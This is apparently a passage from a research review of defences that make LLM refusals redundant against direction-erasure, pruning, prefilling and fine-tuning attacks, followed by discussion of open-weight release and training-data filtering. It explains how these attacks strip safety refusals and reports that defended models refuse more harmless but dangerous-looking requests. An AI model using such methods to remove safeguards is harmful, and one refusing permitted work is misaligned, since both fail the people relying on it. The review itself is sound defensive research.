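Erasing the whole list matters because the model could otherwise return to an earlier direction. For example, suppose the older direction is (1, 0, 0), the newer one is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 1, 3). Erasing only the newer direction subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which still has a component of 0.8 along the older one. Erasing both leaves (0, 0, 3), so the model has to find a new direction.

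Coalson and Hong ran both versions on Llama 3 8B for ten rounds. When each round erased only the newest direction, training produced several directions that affected refusals, but erasing all ten afterwards raised attack success from 0% to 97%. When each round erased all the directions found so far, erasing all ten afterwards raised it to only 1%. The model could still refuse in some way the search hadn't found.

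Some of the ten directions may not work as backups. When added to harmless prompts, only five made the model refuse more than a fifth of them, and three of those made it refuse more than 90%. The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may build refusals in a form that no single direction captures.

The study tested five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, against six kinds of jailbreak prompt. Three of the attacks search for effective prompts, and the study ran those searches on the defended models so that the prompts wouldn't be tuned to the old weights. Average attack success was 1.6%, down from between 11% and 48% in the original models. Latent adversarial training, an older defence that trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its activations, reached 2.1%, and the difference could be chance. A model can therefore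 get about as much protection against jailbreak prompts without separate directions.

The defenses did help when Coalson and Hong recomputed the refusal direction in each defended Llama 3 8B model and erased it. When they computed the direction by averaging, the attack succeeded on 51.5% of requests to the model defended with latent adversarial training and on none to the model defended with Coalson and Hong's own method. When they computed it by optimization, the rates were 23.5% and 17%.

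The defended models kept their scores on general benchmarks, averaging 62.9% accuracy, but they became more cautious. Coalson and Hong report that the models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, but half of that figure comes from everyday instructions that almost no model refuses. On harmless requests that look dangerous, average compliance fell from 92% to 80%. It fell from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B and from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B, and rose slightly in Qwen. With only 50 such requests, a change of a few points means little, but the larger falls are a real drawback of the defense.

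Coalson and Hong also repeated Wei and colleagues' pruning test on four models. Pruning raised the attack success rate to at least 85% on three of the original models while lowering benchmark accuracy by less than 8%. Reaching that rate on the defended versions lowered accuracy by about 19%. The defense may be stronger than these results suggest, because the test searches for refusal phrases and so counts gibberish as a successful attack.

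When an attacker supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the defense lowered average attack success from 49.6% to 21.7% across the five models, but the defended Llama 3 8B still complied with more than 83% of requests. The same model had kept refusing with ten directions erased, so giving refusals backups within the network needn't stop them from depending on the first words of the reply.

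### Whether refusals have really spread

A model that resists pruning may have spread its refusals widely, or it may have moved them to components the attack doesn't search. The pruning attacks in these papers search only feed-forward neurons, so they would miss refusals that had moved into a few attention heads. *Addition by Subtraction* doesn't measure how widely refusals are spread, and uses "denser" to mean only that the model depends less on the neurons it started with. The tests that erase directions make simple relocation less likely, because attention heads as well as neurons can contribute to a refusal direction. Disabling attention heads one at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

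Two other papers try to stop refusals from becoming dependent on another small group of neurons. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, mask the safety neurons and switch off a random selection of other neurons at every step, so that no replacement is always available. On Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, pruning succeeded in at most 37 of 313 attempts. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, repeat the search for safety neurons periodically during training. They argue that a list made only at the start, as in SafeNeuron, goes out of date as the weights change.

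*Addition by Subtraction* reports that no further rounds of searching were needed after the first list of neurons. Both results could be correct, because *Addition by Subtraction* prunes the listed neurons, while SafeNeuron leaves them working.

Independent tests of these defences are scarce. Mask2Shield copies SafeNeuron's published results, and Xie and colleagues' tables contain the same SafeNeuron figures, so they don't look like a new measurement. The two papers also share an author.

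Results for older defences show why outside tests are needed. In *Addition by Subtraction*, circuit breaking worked well against one pruning attack, lowering Llama 3 8B's score from 0.81 to 0.16, but barely helped against the other, where the score went from 0.84 to 0.79. DeepRefusal, which trains a model to keep refusing when a refusal direction is missing, held up against all the attacks but refused 48% of harmless requests that looked dangerous.

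*INSEP* (2026) makes the widest comparison so far, testing seven defences against five attacks on eight base models. It measures coherence, general ability and refusals of harmless requests as well as harm, so a defence can't score well by breaking the model. The paper also proposes its own defence, so the comparison isn't independent.

### Resistance to pruning and resistance to fine-tuning

None of the three defences with detailed results here has been shown to withstand an attacker who retrains the model. Ying and colleagues exclude retraining from the attacks they consider, and *Addition by Subtraction* puts adversarial fine-tuning outside its scope. Coalson and Hong add several attacks in their appendices, but none involves fine-tuning.

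Good results against pruning don't carry over, because pruning has to find the parts that carry refusals, whereas fine-tuning adjusts every part that contributes to them at once. A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model refuses when

(a + b + c) × harm > 1

where harm is 1 for a harmful request. In a fragile model a is 2 and the other two weights are 0. In a redundant model all three are 2.

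Deleting the weight *a* stops the fragile model from refusing, while the redundant model keeps refusing until all three of its weights are deleted. Now suppose both models are fine-tuned on harmful answers, and each step lowers every positive weight by 0.1. The fragile model stops refusing after 10 steps, when *a* has fallen from 2 to 1. In the redundant model, the total starts at 6 and falls by 0.3 per step, so it drops below 1 after 17 steps. Redundancy therefore triples the number of weights that must be pruned, but increases the number of fine-tuning steps by only 70%.

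Real models are more complicated, and some redundant mechanisms might be hard to remove. But the record of other defences isn't encouraging. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning adapted to the defence defeats tamper-resistant training as a class while preserving the model's abilities. It also cites a warning that durability tests are misleading unless the attacker works out the attack again on the defended model. Ying and colleagues meet that standard for pruning, which is one reason to take their result seriously.

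Some studies found freezing layers useful during ordinary fine-tuning, but it too can fail when the training data is hostile. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), freezing layers of a Llama model preserved refusals after training on five harmful examples, but not after one hundred. When the attacker knew about the defence, refusals fell to zero.

Only someone with the weights can prune a model, and that person can generally fine-tune it too. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, its customers can't prune it, though some companies let them fine-tune it. For these models, the new defences are useful because they improve resistance to jailbreak prompts. For a downloadable model, they block pruning, one of the easier ways to remove safety training, but not fine-tuning. That may still stop some people, since pruning can need less computing and no harmful answers to train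 on. Redundant refusals might also survive compression better, which would help developers who want to keep them, but these papers concentrate on deliberate attacks.

### What removable refusals mean for open weights

Researchers who publish ways of removing refusals have had to say whether their work makes open-weight models more dangerous. Wei and colleagues argued that their work added no risk because the base versions of Llama 2, which have no safety training, were already public. Arditi and colleagues accepted that erasing a direction makes refusals slightly easier to remove, but didn't think this substantially changed the risk of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

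The argument from fine-tuning is hard to dispute, because anyone who can compute importance scores could probably also run the few training steps that Qi and colleagues used to undo most of Llama 2's refusals.

The argument from base models is weaker. A base model has had little or no training to follow instructions, so it is less useful for harmful work than a chat model that has stopped refusing. Some base models, such as Olmo 3's, also refuse many unsafe requests. Some developers don't release a base model. OpenAI released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss, so that model has no official unaligned version.

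A more cautious group accepts the same facts but concludes that refusals shouldn't count as a safeguard once the weights are public. If pruning adds little risk because refusals were already easy to remove, a developer can't also cite those refusals as a reason why release is safe. Arditi and colleagues say that current safeguards are not enough to prevent misuse of open models. The disagreement is therefore more about what can support a safety case for an open model than about pruning.

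OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is one example of acting on the cautious view. Its staff assumed that someone would fine-tune the model for harm, so they did this themselves in biology and cybersecurity and judged the release by how capable the altered model became. Whether refusals depend on 3% of the weights or 30% matters little under this approach, because staff test the model after removing its refusals.

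Refusals in an open model are still useful. Most people who download a model, or use an app built on one, never alter its weights, and refusals protect these users from careless or impulsive requests. But refusals offer little protection against someone determined to remove them, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to plan for that person too.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

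If refusals can't keep people from using a dangerous ability in a downloadable model, developers can instead release a model without that ability. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These models did much worse on questions about such threats, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, which was more than ten times better than existing defences added after training.

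Removing an ability after training is much easier to reverse than filtering the subject out of the training data. After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful generation, 30 harmful examples restored most of the ability, because the model still had the knowledge. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject from the beginning.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had supplied it. A model connected to the internet may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, depending on what is publicly available online. Fine-tuning tests don't show this limit of filtering.

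It also matters whether an ability rests on specific facts or on general skill. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering reduced the improvement from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

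A likely reason is that finding a flaw in software takes much the same ability as fixing one. A model trained to read, write and debug code will learn most of what an attacker needs, even if no document in its training data describes an attack. Biology may be different, because some dangerous steps depend on details that are rare in ordinary text and that a model can't easily work out. If so, filtering had a better chance of working in *Deep Ignorance* than in Kimi. The two cases also differ in model size, date and kind of test, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

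Moonshot made Kimi's weights public on 4 November 2026. Anyone can now fine-tune the model on the cyberattack material that the company left out, and a model that already scores 81% may need little of it. The score after such training is what matters for the decision to release, and for a model this capable, the filter might have added only a small delay.
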